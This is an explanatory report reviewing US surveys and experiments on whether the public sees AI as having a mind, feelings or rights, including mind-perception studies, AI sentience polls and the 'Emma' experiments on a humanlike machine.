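# Does the public see AI as fundamentally different from people, and does everyday use change that view?

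## What do surveys measure when they ask how AI differs from people?

Pollsters and psychologists study how people distinguish artificial intelligence (AI), which includes chatbots, voice assistants and self-driving cars, from human beings. They ask whether people think a machine can think or feel, whether they believe they owe it anything, and which jobs and relationships they would let it enter. They also want to know whether people who use AI every day answer these questions differently from people who never use it. Most of the evidence comes from the United States.

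People may think AI differs from humans in kind, belonging to another category whatever it can do, or only in degree, lacking abilities it might one day gain. No national poll appears to have asked the public to choose between these views, or to have asked whether AI is "fundamentally different" from human beings. The nearest wording comes from Gallup, which compared AI with earlier technology rather than with people. According to BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025), 49% of US adults told Gallup that AI was just the latest in a long line of technological advances, and another 49% called it "very different from the technological advancements that came before" and a threat to humans and society. Because the second option combines novelty with danger, neither answer fits someone who thinks AI is new but harmless.

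The big polls of autumn 2026 address the difference between AI and people even less directly. The Associated Press-NORC poll reported in KSAT's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) covers the pace of development, human control, jobs and the political parties. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 16–18 September, covers harm, work and regulation. Anyone who wants to know whether the public sees a difference in kind must therefore infer it from related questions, which do not all have the same subject.

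### Five questions that headlines merge

At least five are in circulation:

- Does today's AI have a mind? This can mean consciousness (having a point of view from which things are perceived or felt), sentience (the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad), or simply the ability to think and plan.
- Could an AI ever have a mind?
- Does an AI's welfare matter for its own sake?
- Should an AI have legal rights?
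- May an AI take a person's place in a social role, as a driver, a doctor or a friend?

Carol, an invented respondent, is a retired bookkeeper who asks a chatbot for recipes most days. She says the chatbot has no mind, but she thinks a future machine could have one because she sees no reason why only brains could produce minds. If that machine could suffer, she thinks its suffering would matter. She would still refuse it legal rights, just as she thinks it wrong to hurt a crab but has never felt that crabs should be able to sue. She is happy for an AI to do her tax return now, even though she thinks it has no mind, but she would not let one sit with her dying sister, however much it could feel.

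Carol's answers don't contradict each other, because they depend on separate matters: what machines are now, what they might become, what makes suffering bad, what the law is for and what she wants from company. A pollster who asked her only about rights would count her among those who reject AI, while one who asked only about future machines would count her among those who think machines could have minds. Her answer about future machines is the most useful for telling whether she thinks AI differs from people in kind or in degree, since her "no" to today's chatbot fits either view.

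Real polls can cause the same confusion. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey by Noble Predictive Insights in which 77% of registered voters thought AI should always be treated as a tool under human control, while 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Legal personhood means holding rights or duties in law, and companies have it. The pollster's founder took the result to show that AI would not soon "basically be considered humans", although voters had given no opinion on that. The question also presents "tool" and "rights" as opposing answers, so a voter who thinks AI is more than a tool but wants no rights for it has to choose one of them or say "not sure".

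Questions about social roles are the easiest to read too much into. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) covers tasks such as driving a taxi, handling someone's finances and analysing military intelligence. A passenger may want a human driver because she thinks humans drive more safely, and she would still want one even if she believed the machine was conscious.

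### Mind perception, experience and agency

Psychologists use the term mind perception for the judgement that something has mental capacities. The term describes what the person judging believes, and people can perceive a mind where there is none or miss one that exists.

The standard account comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), in which online volunteers compared 13 characters two at a time. The characters included a frog, a dog, a baby, adult men and women, a dead woman, God, the respondent and Kismet, a "sociable" robot that responded to people with its gaze, facial expressions and babbling. Each questionnaire covered one of 18 capacities, such as feeling pain or making plans, and respondents marked on a five-point scale which of the two characters had more of it. The researchers averaged the answers from 2,399 completed questionnaires and used factor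 analysis to find capacities whose scores rose and fell together across the characters.

The mental capacities fell into two groups. Hunger, fear and pain belonged to a dimension that the researchers called experience, the capacity to feel. Self-control, morality and memory belonged to agency, the capacity to plan and act. Hunger's tie to experience and self-control's tie to agency both had a strength of 0.97, where the maximum is 1. A character can score high on one dimension and low on the other. According to Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007), respondents gave the baby much experience and little agency, and gave God agency without experience. The robot Kismet landed nearer to God than to the baby. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as placing the robot's agency between that of a young chimpanzee and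 a five-year-old child, and its experience at about that of a dead person.

In the 2007 analysis, consciousness was tied almost equally to both dimensions (0.71 on experience, 0.69 on agency). The researchers had described it to respondents as having experiences and being aware of things. In any poll that uses the word "conscious", two people who both call a chatbot conscious may therefore mean different things, one that it feels and the other that it keeps track of what is going on.

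Researchers have proposed alternatives to the two-dimension scheme. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, argued that it was premature to conclude that people divide mental life into two parts, since the scheme may only capture how they tell different characters apart. Their model has three parts (body, heart and mind), and *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) lists it alongside another three-part model. The two-dimension scheme is still useful for comparing AI with people, because that comparison involves telling one sort of character from another.

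The Harvard Gazette quotes Kurt Gray, one of the 2007 researchers, as linking perceived experience to rights and perceived agency to responsibility. Harm matters to a thing that can feel pain in a way that damage doesn't matter to a calculator. If a thing can plan and restrain itself, it makes sense to blame it for what it does.

Survey answers broadly follow this reasoning, except on free will. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports how roughly 770 members of the public rated the capacities that might earn a being moral consideration, meaning that it "matters for its own sake". Emotions contribute "a great deal" according to 44% of them, compared with 25% for intelligence. But 39% said the same of free will, which looks more like agency than feeling. Ladak and colleagues studied 14 AI systems and found that perceived experience was more than twice as strong a predictor as perceived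 agency of how much moral care people thought a system deserved.

These are correlations, and an experiment suggests the causal link may be weaker. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) had 256 US adults read about Corion, a fictional office assistant. Half read that a cool breeze gave Corion intense pleasure, and half read that Corion felt nothing. The sentient version raised ratings of Corion's mind by about 45 points on a 100-point scale. Agreement that fairness applies to AIs rose by only about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Agreement that AIs deserve respectful treatment rose slightly less, and that change was not statistically significant. Part of the gap is probably due to the questionnaire, which asked about Corion's mind but about the moral treatment of "robots/AIs" in general. Participants could have felt concern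 for Corion without extending it to other AIs. Still, judging that something can feel seems to have a fairly weak effect on moral concern.

### Who answers the questions

A nationally representative sample is one that researchers draw or weight to match a country's adult population. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, does both. According to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), Pew mails invitations to random households from a postal file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and selects the adult with the next birthday in each household. It then weights the answers so that the sample matches the country on age, education, race, party, frequency of internet use and several other traits.

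Even this method misses most of the people it tries to reach. When Pew ran its AI survey in February 2026, 87% of the panel members it approached answered, but the response rate was 3% after counting everyone who had ignored the original letter, declined to join or dropped out. Weighting can correct for traits that Pew measures, such as internet use, but it can correct for a dislike of technology that makes people throw the letter away only to the extent that those traits capture it.

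Members of an opt-in panel, by contrast, signed up to take surveys. Prolific, an online platform that supplies participants for many academic studies, is the usual example. Ladak and colleagues matched their 975 Prolific participants to the US population by age, sex and ethnicity, but people who volunteer for online studies may still be more comfortable with AI than others in the same demographic groups. CBS News also calls its YouGov sample nationally representative and describes how it was weighted, but the label alone does not show how respondents were recruited.

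How much this matters depends on the claim. Pauketat's team also used Prolific, but they compared two randomly formed halves of the same pool, and an unusual pool distorts the difference between the halves much less than it distorts the result for either half. A percentage such as "a fifth of Americans believe X" is subject to the larger distortion. Switching pools can also distort comparisons over time. Jason Jones and Steven Skiena of Stony Brook University surveyed nearly 500 Americans through Google Surveys in 2021 and a similar number through Prolific in 2023. TBR News Media's *What does the American public really think of AI?* reports that they switched because Google had closed its service. Any change between their two surveys could be partly due to the switch.

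### How common AI use is, and what counts as use

Claims about "AI users" depend just as much on how surveys define the term. The main source here, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), surveyed 5,119 US adults on 17–23 February 2026, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. YouGov (2026) polled Americans in almost the same week. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* and a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, add two more definitions.

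| Source | What respondents reported | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Rutgers University | Have used at least one major AI tool | 72% |
| YouGov | Have used AI | 63% |
| Pew Research Center | Ever use an AI chatbot | 49% |
| Future of Life Institute | Use AI tools weekly or more | 46% |
| Pew Research Center | Interact with AI several times a day or more | 36% |
| Pew Research Center | Use a chatbot at least once a day | 24% |
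| YouGov | Use AI regularly | 23% |
| Pew Research Center | Feel extremely or very confident using chatbots | 18% |

Between a quarter and nearly three-quarters of the country are AI users, depending on the definition. The category "have used" includes people who tried ChatGPT once and gave up. Questions about confidence measure how people rate their own skill, which is different from use, since someone can use a chatbot daily without feeling good at it.

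People also encounter AI outside chatbots. Only 16% of adults use a chatbot several times a day or more, yet 36% say they interact with AI that often. (Pew asked for "just your impression", so the 36% measures contact that people notice.) Among adults, 35% have a smart speaker and 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Since only 49% use chatbots, at least 11% read those summaries but don't use chatbots. Comparing users with non-users therefore often means comparing people who have more contact with AI with people who have less, and very few Americans in either group have had none.

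People mostly use chatbots for practical purposes. Pew Research Center found that 42% of adults use them to search for information and 38% of employed adults use them for work. One in ten adults use them for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Users also differ from non-users in age and income, apart from any differences in their views on AI minds or rights. Gottfried and colleagues report that 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and older. They also report use by 66% of adults in upper-income households and 41% in lower-income ones.

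People also differ in what they take "AI" to mean. In Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), 29% of respondents named chatbots as the first type of AI that came to mind. Another 8% named robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*, 7% named images and videos, and 6% named generative AI or language models. Other answers included search engines, virtual assistants and scams, and 8% gave no answer. So when a pollster asks whether "AI" could have feelings, fewer than a third of respondents are likely to think first of a chatbot, and some are thinking of a film robot written to have feelings.

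## Does the public think today's AI has a mind?

In spring 2023, about a fifth of US adults said some AI was already sentient. About two-fifths said none was, and almost as many were not sure. These figures come from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a US research group, began in 2021.

Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, report the survey's first three rounds. They surveyed 1,232 adults in November and December 2021, asked 1,169 new participants the same questions in April and May 2023, and asked another 1,099 people a different set of questions between May and July 2023. They recruited through commercial survey panels, balanced each sample against the census by age, gender, race, income and education, and then weighted the answers. The samples are nationally representative in that sense,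 although they came from opt-in panels.

The researchers asked whether "any robots/AIs that currently exist" were sentient. In 2023, 18.8% answered yes, 42.2% no and 39.0% "not sure". The same page of the survey defined sentience, with happiness and suffering as examples, which should have stopped some people from confusing it with intelligence. Because the question covered any existing robot or AI, someone who thinks ChatGPT feels nothing but suspects that a laboratory has built a robot that does should answer yes. The share of Americans who think their own chatbot has feelings should therefore be at most 18.8%, if people answer consistently.

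A "not sure" answer is also hard to interpret, because the person may not know what today's machines can do or may not know what it takes to feel something.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* asked for a probability instead. In May 2024 it surveyed a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults, along with 582 AI researchers who had published at major conferences. Its definition of subjective experience covered seeing and hearing as well as pleasure and pain. This is broader than the AIMS definition of sentience, since a machine that saw colours but never enjoyed or disliked anything would qualify.

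Some respondents estimated the probability that AI would have subjective experience by a given date, while others estimated the date for a given probability, so only the first group gave a figure for the present. Among members of the public in that group, the median probability for 2024 was 5% and the mean was 16%. The AI researchers gave a median of 1% and a mean of 12%. Among both the public and the researchers, most people gave a very low number, and a minority gave a much higher one that pulled up the mean. Members of the public were not especially confident in their forecasts. Their median confidence was 52%, and the survey labelled 50% "somewhat confident".

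A third approach produces the highest figures. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) reports a survey about ChatGPT alone. (Large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text, power chatbots.) In July and August 2024, 410 US adults from Prolific, balanced by age and gender, rated ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness from 1, "clearly does not have conscious experiences", to 100, "clearly has conscious experiences". About 43% chose 1. The researchers count the other 57% as attributing some possibility of consciousness to ChatGPT. By the same method, the figure was two-thirds in an earlier sample from July 2023. However, the median rating in 2024 was 6 and the mean was 21.5.

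### Why the estimates disagree

A newspaper could report from these studies that the typical American sees a 5% chance that AI has a mind, that a fifth of Americans believe it has one, or that most do. These differences come mostly from different ways of counting similar opinions.

Two surveys can count the same opinion about ChatGPT differently. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that ChatGPT is conscious would probably choose a number near 5 on a scale from 1 to 100. A researcher who counts every answer above the bottom of the scale would put them with the majority who see some possibility of consciousness. If a pollster asked them whether ChatGPT is conscious, yes or no, they would say no, and the pollster would count them as a non-believer.

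The same thing can happen with a whole population. Imagine 100 people: 40 are certain that AI has no subjective experience and give a probability of 0%, 40 agree with Ravi and give 5%, and 20 give 70%. Suppose also that only the last 20 would answer "yes" to a direct question. The table compares these invented people with the published results.

| Way of counting | 100 invented people | Published result | Source |
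|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability | 5% | 5% | *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* |
| Mean probability | 16% | 16% | *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* |
| Share who answer "yes" | 20% | 19% | Anthis and colleagues |
| Share above the bottom of the scale | 60% | 57% | Colombatto and colleagues |

If the 40 people at 5% all chose "not sure" and the 40 at 0% all chose "no", the split between yes, no and not sure would also come close to the AIMS result. This example shows that the published figures could range from 5% to well over half without anyone changing their mind or contradicting themselves. It doesn't prove that the three samples held the same views, because it was built to match the results and many other sets of opinions would fit too.

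There are also real differences between the studies. "Sentient", "conscious" and "subjective experience" have overlapping meanings, and in the 2007 study of mind perception, people had already tied consciousness almost equally to feeling and to agency. One survey asked about any existing robot or AI, while another asked about ChatGPT. A rating of 6 out of 100 could mean a 6% chance of full consciousness, near-certainty of a very faint consciousness, or a reluctance to choose the end of the scale.

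Counting every answer above the lowest option as belief that AI is conscious can be misleading. *AI and Consciousness* (Comșa, 2026), a paper by a Google DeepMind researcher, treats several surveys as evidence that the public is increasingly ready to see AI as conscious. In one of them, a 2023 study by Scott and colleagues, a majority of users attributed at least some degree of consciousness to the language model GPT-3, to a voice chatbot and to a robot vacuum cleaner. The study had only 100 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, but the vacuum cleaner result is a better reason for caution. If most people will attribute "some degree" of consciousness to a vacuum cleaner, then attributing it to a chatbot doesn't show that they think the chatbot has a mind. As for whether the public's readiness is growing, Anthis and colleagues found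 no significant change between 2021 and 2023 in answers about whether current AI is sentient.

Some pollsters instead ask whether an AI has ever *seemed* conscious. A person can have that impression briefly and then dismiss it, so answering yes doesn't necessarily mean they believe an AI is conscious.

The 18.8% figure is the best available estimate of how many people believe that some AI is sentient, although it dates from 2023 and includes people who were thinking of machines other than chatbots. The 5% median is a better measure of how seriously a typical person takes the possibility. The 57% and two-thirds figures measure how many people do not rule it out completely, which is a much weaker attitude than belief.

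### What mock jurors said about the AI they use

More recent ratings come from *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026), a study of how jurors might divide the blame when AI contributes to an accident or a loss. Each of the 199 US participants from Prolific read about two harmful incidents and divided the fault among the people, the company and the AI system involved. The researchers then told participants to forget the fictional systems and think about the ones they used themselves, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

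Participants answered four questions about those systems on sliders from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("A great deal"). For agency, they rated how far generative AI can make plans and work towards goals, and how far it can exercise self-control. For experience, they rated how far it can feel physical or emotional pain, and how far it can feel physical or emotional pleasure. On both pain and pleasure, 66% of participants answered exactly 0. Nguyen and colleagues do not report average scores for agency or experience, so their results can't show how much more agency than experience participants saw in generative AI.

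The other 34% scored pain, pleasure or both above 0. That is well below the 57% who rated ChatGPT's consciousness above the bottom of the scale in 2024, but the difference doesn't mean that belief fell. Pain is a narrower idea than consciousness, and a person can think a chatbot is dimly aware of a conversation without thinking it could be hurt. The mock jurors were also unusual. All of them had at least a bachelor's degree and had passed an arithmetic question and a reading test before the study began. Most had also spent a good part of an hour deciding whether an AI system could be at fault for someone's lost money or damaged kidneys before they reached the sliders.

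A score of 0 is a stronger answer than a "no" in a poll because it rules out even a little pain or a small chance of it. But it applies only to the systems people use now, so it is consistent with seeing AI as different from people in either degree or kind.

Ratings of pain and pleasure were highly consistent with each other (reliability of 0.92, where the maximum is 1), while ratings of planning and self-control were less so (0.60). Some participants may think an AI plans well but lacks self-control, which would make "agency" a less coherent category for chatbots than it was for frogs, babies and God.

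Perceived mind also did little to predict blame. Participants who saw more agency in everyday AI assigned slightly more fault to the fictional systems, with a correlation of 0.12. The correlation for experience was 0.11, and neither differed reliably from zero. This is weak evidence against Kurt Gray's idea that people link agency with responsibility, because participants rated the minds of everyday systems but assigned blame to fictional ones. Someone can think that ChatGPT has little self-control and still blame a fictional program that deleted a shopkeeper's records without asking.

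### Thinking without feeling

People are much more willing to say that AI thinks than that it feels. In the main 2023 AIMS survey, participants rated current AIs from 0 to 100 on four capacities. The average ratings were 67 for thinking analytically, 54 for being rational, and 37 each for experiencing emotions and having feelings.

Colombatto and colleagues found a wider gap for ChatGPT. Participants rated it on ten capacities related to intelligence, including memory, planning and reasoning, and ten related to experience, including fear, guilt and pleasure. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. An analysis of which ratings rose and fell together produced the same two groups, so participants were not simply rating how impressive they found ChatGPT.

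Both studies found a gap, but they differ on how much feeling people see in AI. The average was 37 for all AI, about three times the 12 for ChatGPT. Part of the difference may come from what people had in mind, since the AIMS definition of "robots/AIs" covered virtual copies of human brains as well as ordinary computer programs. The list of specific emotions in the ChatGPT study may also have made people more sceptical, because it is easier to believe a machine has "feelings" in general than to imagine one feeling guilty or resentful. The studies also drew participants from different survey panels.

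The way researchers describe AI could also affect the answers. Participants in the supplementary AIMS survey rated large language models 58 for analytical thinking and 32 for having feelings. Both ratings were lower than those the main survey's participants gave AI in general, even though language models talk about feelings more fluently than other AI systems. The supplementary survey defined language models as "algorithms" that process and generate text, while both surveys defined robots and AIs as "intelligent entities built by humans", which sounds more like something with a mind. Nobody tested the two descriptions against each other, so the wording is only a possible explanation.

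Participants in the supplementary survey gave language models 41 for self-awareness, 43 for having their own motivations and 44 for seeking power. These scores fall between those for feelings and the score for analytical thinking, but they are closer to those for feelings, even though motivation and power-seeking sound like agency. People may accept that a program can work through a problem but doubt that it wants anything.

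*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners. Among the public, 74% strongly held that AI cannot be creative, compared with 32% of the practitioners. This was a convenience sample of mostly Europeans, recruited through university mailing lists, Reddit and other online channels, so the percentages don't describe any country. The result is still interesting because more than half of the public group used chatbots and had presumably seen them write things. Loakman and Lin point out that people often connect creativity with intention and lived experience. Someone might therefore agree that a chatbot can produce a new poem but refuse to call it creative, because they don't think the chatbot had anything it wanted to express.

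Participants did not rate a human being on the same scales, so the scores can't show how far below a person they would place AI. The scores do suggest that the gap is largest for experience. A respondent who gives ChatGPT 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience is treating it as a capable thinker with almost no inner life. Comșa also notes that people attribute much less sentience to AI than to living things.

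### Seeing a mind and taking its advice

Some worry that people who see minds in machines will trust the machines too much. Colombatto and colleagues tested this by giving the same 410 participants a quiz. In each of 40 rounds, participants chose which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw an answer presented as ChatGPT's, and could then change their own.

The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy. It was right about 62% of the time, almost exactly as often as the participants' own first answers. It contradicted participants in 39% of rounds, and they followed it in 58% of those. On average, deferring to "ChatGPT" barely changed their accuracy, which went from 62.7% to 63.1%.

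Participants who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who attributed more experience to it did so slightly less often. The researchers suggest that people may expect an emotional machine to be volatile or biased, which would make it a poor source of population figures.

People who attributed more consciousness to AI were not more likely to take its advice, contrary to the worry that they would be. The correlation was weak and negative (−0.10). The evidence for a small negative link was inconclusive, even after the researchers extended recruitment from a planned 200 participants to a maximum of 500, before exclusions. The evidence against a positive link was strong, as the results were about 50 times as likely with no correlation as with a positive one.

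People who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT reported trusting its advice more in general, with a correlation of 0.25, but they did not follow it more often in the quiz. Colombatto and colleagues think this may be partly because the word "consciousness" covers both intelligence and experience. Attributing intelligence to ChatGPT was associated with taking its advice more often, and attributing experience to it with taking its advice less often, so the two associations could cancel out.

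The study measured people's existing beliefs without trying to change them, so it can't show that seeing ChatGPT as intelligent causes people to listen to it. Relying on chatbots may instead lead people to think of them as clever. A population quiz is also a poor guide to whether people trust chatbots with more personal decisions. Someone who thinks his chatbot understands loneliness might well trust it more about whether to call his brother, even though he has no reason to trust it more about the population of Colombia.

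## Would people accept a perfectly humanlike machine as conscious?

People who say today's chatbots aren't conscious may think AI isn't good enough yet, or they may think machines are different in kind from people. Asking about a machine that nobody could tell apart from a human should separate these views, because people who hold the second would still say it isn't conscious, while those who hold the first would have little reason to.

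Ali Ladak and Lucius Caviola asked Americans about such machines in *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, which reports one main experiment and four supplementary ones, with 3,455 participants in all. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data. On average, participants attributed about as much consciousness to the most advanced imaginary AI as to an ant, and far less than to a chimpanzee or a human.

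### An imaginary colleague

In a 2025 PRISM podcast interview, *A Future with Digital Minds?*, Caviola described the main experiment. A representative sample of more than 1,000 US adults imagined living in 2100 and meeting a new colleague, Emma, on a one-hour video call. Emma was shy at first, then opened up about her life and dreams. Participants learned only afterwards that Emma was an AI designed to look, behave and express feelings just like a human.

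Each participant read one of six versions of the story, chosen at random, and rated from 0 to 100 how far Emma had "real feelings". They also rated a human, a chimpanzee, an ant and ChatGPT. The human scored close to 100 and the chimpanzee a little lower. Caviola reports ratings of roughly 45 for the ant and roughly 10 for ChatGPT.

| What the story added | Emma's average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the video call | Just above ChatGPT |
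| All experts agree that Emma has feelings | Between ChatGPT and the ant |
| A year of daily contact and a strong emotional bond | Below the ant |
| Emma is an exact digital copy of a human brain | Very slightly below the ant |
| Emma has a robotic body that looks and moves like a human one | Level with the ant |
| Emma was a human friend whose brain cells surgeons replaced with chips | Above the ant, but closer to it than to the chimpanzee |

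Each version of Emma keeps the details of the earlier ones, so by the fourth she has a copied brain, the backing of every expert and a year of friendship with the participant. The experiment can therefore show what each detail adds to the ones before it, but not what effect it would have alone.

Comparing the later ratings to an ant makes them sound lower than they were, since 45 is near the middle of the scale. Caviola used other creatures for comparison because it is hard to judge moral weight from a number alone. He pointed out that ordinary people don't spend much time or money on the well-being of a single ant.

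Participants were also deeply divided, which the averages don't show. For the more advanced systems, *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports that many participants gave very low ratings and others gave very high ones. Several details about Emma raised the ratings, which should not have happened if everyone saw a strict difference in kind. Some people will evidently accept a machine as conscious, while others won't, whatever they learn about it.

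The last version raised the ratings most. In it, Emma has been the participant's close friend since childhood and chooses to have surgery. Chips replace her neurons one at a time, each doing exactly what the old cell did, and at every step she confirms that she feels the same. Anyone who thinks the final Emma feels nothing has to say when her feelings stopped, or how they faded without her noticing. Even so, the average rating stayed well below the chimpanzee's.

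This Emma has a human past, shared memories and a living body, so it is hard to tell which part of the story influenced people's answers. An earlier version of the research, *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025), describes an Emma with a biological body and, instead of a brain, a chip holding an exact digital copy of one. People rated that Emma no higher than an ant. So the body alone probably didn't make the difference, and having once been a person may have mattered more.

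In that earlier version, set in 2200, every participant learned that all experts believed Emma had feelings. Even so, 70% of those who read the basic story rated the ant above Emma.

### Why participants refused

Many participants in the earlier study said that Emma lacked the biology that feelings need. Carter Allen and Caviola found a similar resistance in a separate experiment. They told participants that a "digital human" had exactly the same capacities for suffering and pleasure as a biological one, but participants still attributed only about half as much sentience to it. Giving it a lower rating amounts to rejecting the premise. This result is some of the best evidence that people see a difference in kind, but it also shows a problem with the method, because participants who reject the premise are not really answering the researchers' question.

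Caviola suggests that people may also believe that feeling requires a soul, that nothing artificially created can feel, or that consciousness involves more than processing information. The last view is respectable among philosophers, only 33% of whom endorse functionalism, the theory that what makes something a mind is what it does rather than what it is made of. A strict functionalist would have to give the copied brain the same rating as a human.

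People may also have self-interested reasons to deny that a machine is conscious. In *What will society think about AI consciousness?*, Caviola, Sebo and Birch (2025) draw lessons from how people perceive animal minds, and point to social and economic influences as well as psychological ones. People have often denied that animals have minds when admitting it would threaten a practice such as eating them. If Emma could suffer, her employer might owe her rest or pay, so people who benefit from her work have a reason to doubt that she can. None of the Emma experiments tested this explanation.

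Expert opinion had less influence than people's own accounts suggest. In the May 2024 survey reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 78% of the public called the views of technical AI researchers "very" or "extremely" important for deciding whether a system has subjective experience, and 73% said the same of neuroscientists and psychologists. Yet Emma was still rated below the ant when every expert vouched for her. In another comparison Caviola reports, expert backing moved ratings by only about five points out of 100. (The article gives averages of 8.6 and 13.8, apparently in the wrong order.) Perhaps participants found the unanimity hard to believe. Real experts are far from such agreement, and Comșa notes that no scientific theory of consciousness is universally accepted.

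The share of Americans who rule out machine feelings altogether varies by survey. In Ladak and Caviola's research, 44% said that AI can never have feelings, 31% were unsure and 25% thought it possible. Caviola compares these figures with the 2023 AIMS survey, where 24% thought AI sentience impossible, 38% were unsure and 38% thought it possible. People who rule out machine feelings see AI as fundamentally different from people in this respect.

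### What the public expects by 2100

People seem much more open to the idea when researchers ask about the future in general. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, the median public respondent gave a 30% chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2034 and a 60% chance by 2100. When asked separately for the chance that no AI would ever have it, the public gave a median answer of 25%, compared with 10% among AI researchers.

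Opinions were as divided here as they were about Emma. For 2100, a quarter of the public gave a probability of about 24% or less, and another quarter gave 95% or more. For "never", a quarter gave 3% or less, and another quarter gave 70% or more.

The survey also produced a more dramatic forecast, which should be read with caution. Some respondents were given a probability and had to supply a year, and their medians were 2050 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. They could not choose "never", and the analysis excluded any year from 9999 onwards, so it would have dropped the answer of anyone who typed an enormous number to mean "never". The 50% estimate holds up better than the 90% one. When the researchers fitted curves to all the answers, the date at which people reached 50% did not differ significantly between the two question formats.

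The public expects conscious AI by 2100 but rates Emma, who lives in 2100, below an ant. Part of the explanation for this apparent contradiction is that the forecast covers any AI system, so respondents can think it likely that somebody will eventually build a conscious machine and still doubt that Emma is one. They also weren't confident that humans could recognise a conscious machine, putting the chance at a median of 60%.

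The two questions are also worded differently. The forecasting survey defined subjective experience broadly enough to include seeing and hearing, whereas the people rating Emma judged "real feelings". According to the survey's paper, emphasising pleasure and pain may make people more sceptical. The ratings of Emma, like those of ChatGPT, also aren't probabilities.

These differences explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it. A cell-by-cell copy of a brain that every expert believes is conscious is about as strong a candidate for machine consciousness as anyone could describe. If people really thought there was a 60% chance of conscious AI by 2100, they should take that candidate more seriously than the averages suggest. Caviola leaves open why people are more receptive to the idea in the abstract than in a concrete case. Perhaps people asked about the distant future extrapolate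 from technical progress, while people asked about Emma picture a machine pretending to be a woman.

The forecasts are therefore weak evidence that the public would accept any given machine as conscious. But they do show that most people haven't ruled out machine consciousness in principle, which makes it unlikely that the public sees a firm difference in kind between AI and people.

### Which jobs seem to need an inner life

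In the same survey, about 420 members of the public and 280 AI researchers judged which tasks an AI would need subjective experience to do at least as well as a skilled human.

| Task | Public: needs subjective experience | AI researchers: needs subjective experience |
|---|---|---|
| Serve as a therapist | 68% | 43% |
| Act as a fair judge | 61% | 33% |
| Write a complex book | 56% | 34% |
| Make a film that resonates | 51% | 30% |
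| Compose evocative music | 46% | 27% |
| Teach | 38% | 23% |
| Run a political campaign | 33% | 20% |
| Develop a scientific theory | 31% | 25% |
| Hold a convincing online chat | 31% | 21% |
| Make a blockbuster film | 27% | 19% |
| Write a bestseller | 26% | 16% |
| Compose a top-40 song | 24% | 13% |
| Accumulate vast wealth | 20% | 10% |

Most of the public thought that four of the tasks required subjective experience: therapy, fair judging, writing a complex book and making a film that resonates. No task got a majority among the AI researchers.

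People seem to think a task requires subjective experience when it depends on understanding what something is like for somebody else. The three pairs of creative tasks show this most clearly. 26% thought writing a bestseller required subjective experience, but 56% thought writing a complex book did, and songs and films show a similar gap between selling well and moving an audience. Intellectual difficulty doesn't explain the ranking, since developing a new scientific theory ranks well below reaching a fair verdict.

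The answer about online chat helps explain Emma's poor ratings. If 64% of people think a machine could chat convincingly without any subjective experience, an hour of friendly, convincing conversation gives them little reason to think Emma has any.

An AI that matched the best human therapists would be a harder test. Someone who had said that therapy requires subjective experience could conclude either that the AI has it or that therapy never required it. The survey doesn't show which conclusion people would draw, but psychologists have studied a related habit of revising what counts as human when machines improve.

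### Moving the definition of human

Santoro and Monin (2023) began with a list of 20 human traits. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20. The researchers called the traits with a small gap "shared" and those with a large gap "distinctive". They then had about 800 people read an article and rate how essential each trait was to being human. Half read "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the rest read about the remarkable attributes of trees.

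People who had read about AI rated distinctively human traits, such as personality, morality and relationships, as more essential to being human than people who had read about trees did. Santoro and Monin named this the AI Effect.

The effect makes it harder to tell whether people see humans and machines as different in kind or only in degree. A person could accept that machines are catching up on one ability after another, which is a difference of degree, and still place humans in a separate category by redefining humanity each time as whatever machines can't yet do. But one experiment with a short article can't show that anyone does this over a lifetime, and people can rate morality as essential to humans without believing that a machine could never have it.

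No one seems to have directly repeated the experiment since 2025, but related studies suggest that AI doesn't always push people to defend the boundary between humans and machines. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that machines with social and emotional abilities lead people to see a humanlike mind in them, and then to judge real people, particularly employees, as less human. People's view of humans falls towards their lower view of the machine, and the research links this to mistreatment. The effect weakened when the machine had abilities unlike any human's, and people contrasted the two instead. That would make someone like Emma a greater threat to the boundary than an obviously alien AI.

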